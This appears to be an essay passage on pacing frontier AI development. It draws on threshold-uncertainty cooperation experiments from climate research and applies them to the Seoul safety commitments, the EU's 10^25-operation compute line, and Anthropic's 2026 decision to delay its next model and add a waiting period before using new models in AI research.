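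The newest proposals would limit the pace at which AI models help build their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants American law to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which names no limit but asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", which is close to a focal point.

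### Known and unknown danger lines

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested in the laboratory whether a threshold can make people cooperate without enforcement. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, they put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy 10 poker chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 in total, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a non-binding group target and made non-binding pledges of how many chips they would buy.

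A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6 and spared the buyer a €15 loss if the others also bought their share. Eight of ten groups reached the threshold of 150 chips. In each of the other two, one person bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups succeeded when the students knew the threshold but not the exact size of the loss.

The researchers then told other groups only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. An expensive chip cost €1 but was worth only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and the usual €0.05. No individual had a selfish reason to buy it, although it was worth €2 to the group as a whole. These groups proposed higher targets than the others (166 chips on average, compared with 152) but bought about half as many chips (77, compared with 151), and all ten hit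 disaster.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the range to find out how much uncertainty groups can tolerate.

| Threshold (chips) | Value of a decisive or extra chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
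| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down roughly where the theory predicted, once an extra chip was worth less than the €1 it cost. (The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so the later paper probably reuses those groups.)

Other experiments suggest that uncertainty about a threshold makes groups less likely to reach it but does not always stop them. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played for ten rounds, so players could see whether the others were keeping their word. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% reached it, while 30% of those facing a wide range of possible thresholds reached the midpoint of that range. *Sensitivity of collective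 action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell), which reports a larger experiment with 750 people, found that cost also matters. Every group met a known threshold that took half of its money, but only 64% met one that took three-quarters.

In all these games the threshold is a real danger line, and crossing it automatically brings the loss. Agreed thresholds do not mark where serious harm begins, even though diplomats could choose 2°C and EU lawmakers can set their line at exactly 10^25 operations. For AI, the experiments therefore predict roughly what happened after Paris: ambitious goals, weaker pledges and still weaker action.

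A reliable penalty could change that, because a developer who expects a large fine for crossing a known line is in much the same position as the students with the 150-chip threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for the climate and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The basic incentive problem is the same, although students playing for a few euros are a poor model of governments or companies.

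### Where the climate comparison breaks down

In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on AI, modelled on the 1992 climate convention. OpenAI's leaders had preferred a nuclear analogy in 2023. They wanted an international body that could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and they also suggested a cap on how fast frontier AI could improve each year. The Paris Agreement has no such inspectors. The nuclear analogy seems better for a strict limit, because AI lacks most of what helped Paris work without enforcement.

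Climate negotiators have a stable measure, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about as much warming in 2035 as in 2015. AI developers, however, keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If they needed a third as much each year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. It would be just as dangerous but far below the EU's threshold.

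The pace of AI research is even harder to measure. Anthropic also has a threshold for this, a doubling of the rate of progress with help from AI. In August 2026 the company reported a speed-up of less than twofold. Zinner reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw unpublished data and calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the speed-up was 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July, though Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. Outsiders can't check the speed-up as easily as a country's coal consumption, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*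 (2026).

Warming depends on total emissions, so analysts could turn the 1.5°C goal into an emissions budget and a deadline. No similar budget links a safe level of AI to a deadline or to one company's share of the effort. A waiting period before companies use a new model in research does at least give them a definite task. If a company trains a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of research about 8% of the time, and a 90-day wait about half the time.

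Cheap solar panels let governments cut emissions without giving up electricity, but AI companies have no obvious substitute for using AI in their research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing as claiming that the company would lose to its rivals if it did not automate research. Technical progress made the Paris goal cheaper to meet, but it makes a compute threshold easier to evade and a capability threshold cheaper to cross.

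AI's one clear advantage is that only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so they can watch each other more easily than nearly 200 countries can. But each company's compliance matters more. If a country with 5% of the world's emissions ignores the Paris goal, cuts by the other countries still help, whereas if one AI company in five ignores a limit on dangerous models, the restraint of the other four may achieve very little. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is one reason he opposes a general pause.

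AI also leaves less time than climate change to correct mistakes. Governments take stock of the Paris goal every five years. If AI progress has doubled in speed, five years now bring as much progress as ten did before. According to Zinner, Anthropic has admitted in its filings that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened.

### The safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

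The timing suggests that the promise affected some of the companies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published a framework or a draft in the first half of February 2025, just before the deadline, which was probably not a coincidence. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit. So the companies with the most advanced models did not need the commitment, though Google may have been anticipating it. Several signatories, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, missed the deadline.

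Companies can publish a framework much more easily than they can follow one. xAI promised to finish its draft within three months and took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety report until weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise.

Companies have also loosened the commitments themselves. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its safety measures fell behind. The current version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Players in a stag hunt behave this way when they doubt that the others will join in.

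The best evidence that capability thresholds change conduct comes from 2025. In May, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies had written down the threshold and the response beforehand. But they might have added the same safeguards anyway for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, and neither withheld its model.

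### Has the EU's compute line changed anything?

The EU's duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November 2026 the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk. It is too early to tell whether the threat of a fine will change how companies behave.

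OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for these duties in 2025, while Meta refused. The signatures are weak evidence of an effect, because the three signers already had frameworks that covered much of what the code requires. Mistral is a better test, since it signed the code without having published a framework for the Seoul deadline. If its testing became much more thorough after August 2025, the law would be a likely cause. There seems to be no public study of whether this happened.

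If the duties were a heavy burden, developers might also train an unusual number of models just below 10^25 operations. Researchers could look for such a cluster, but many developers no longer reveal how much compute they use. As with Paris, a comparison group is hard to find, because the law covers every large developer that sells in Europe, wherever it is based.

### Anthropic's delay

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a filing that it had met its threshold for the pace of research. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Twenty days later it said it would postpone training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research, according to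 Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

The order of events fits the idea that crossing the threshold slowed Anthropic down. In late October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's first filing that it would not slow down unilaterally.

But Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). Zinner lists closer monitoring, security research and more testing among the responses in Anthropic's policy, but not a delay. Amodei presents the new measures as a demonstration of the law he wants, so the company might have taken them without any threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already made much of what he wanted in September law.

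Anthropic's share price rose about 8% after the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little. A move of that size was not unusual, since the shares had already risen from below $83 the week before to above $91 by the time of the news.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Their closeness also makes the delay a useful test of how rivals respond. If they adopt waiting periods too, Anthropic's 14 days could become a common benchmark, but if they use the time to catch up, Anthropic will find it harder to wait again.
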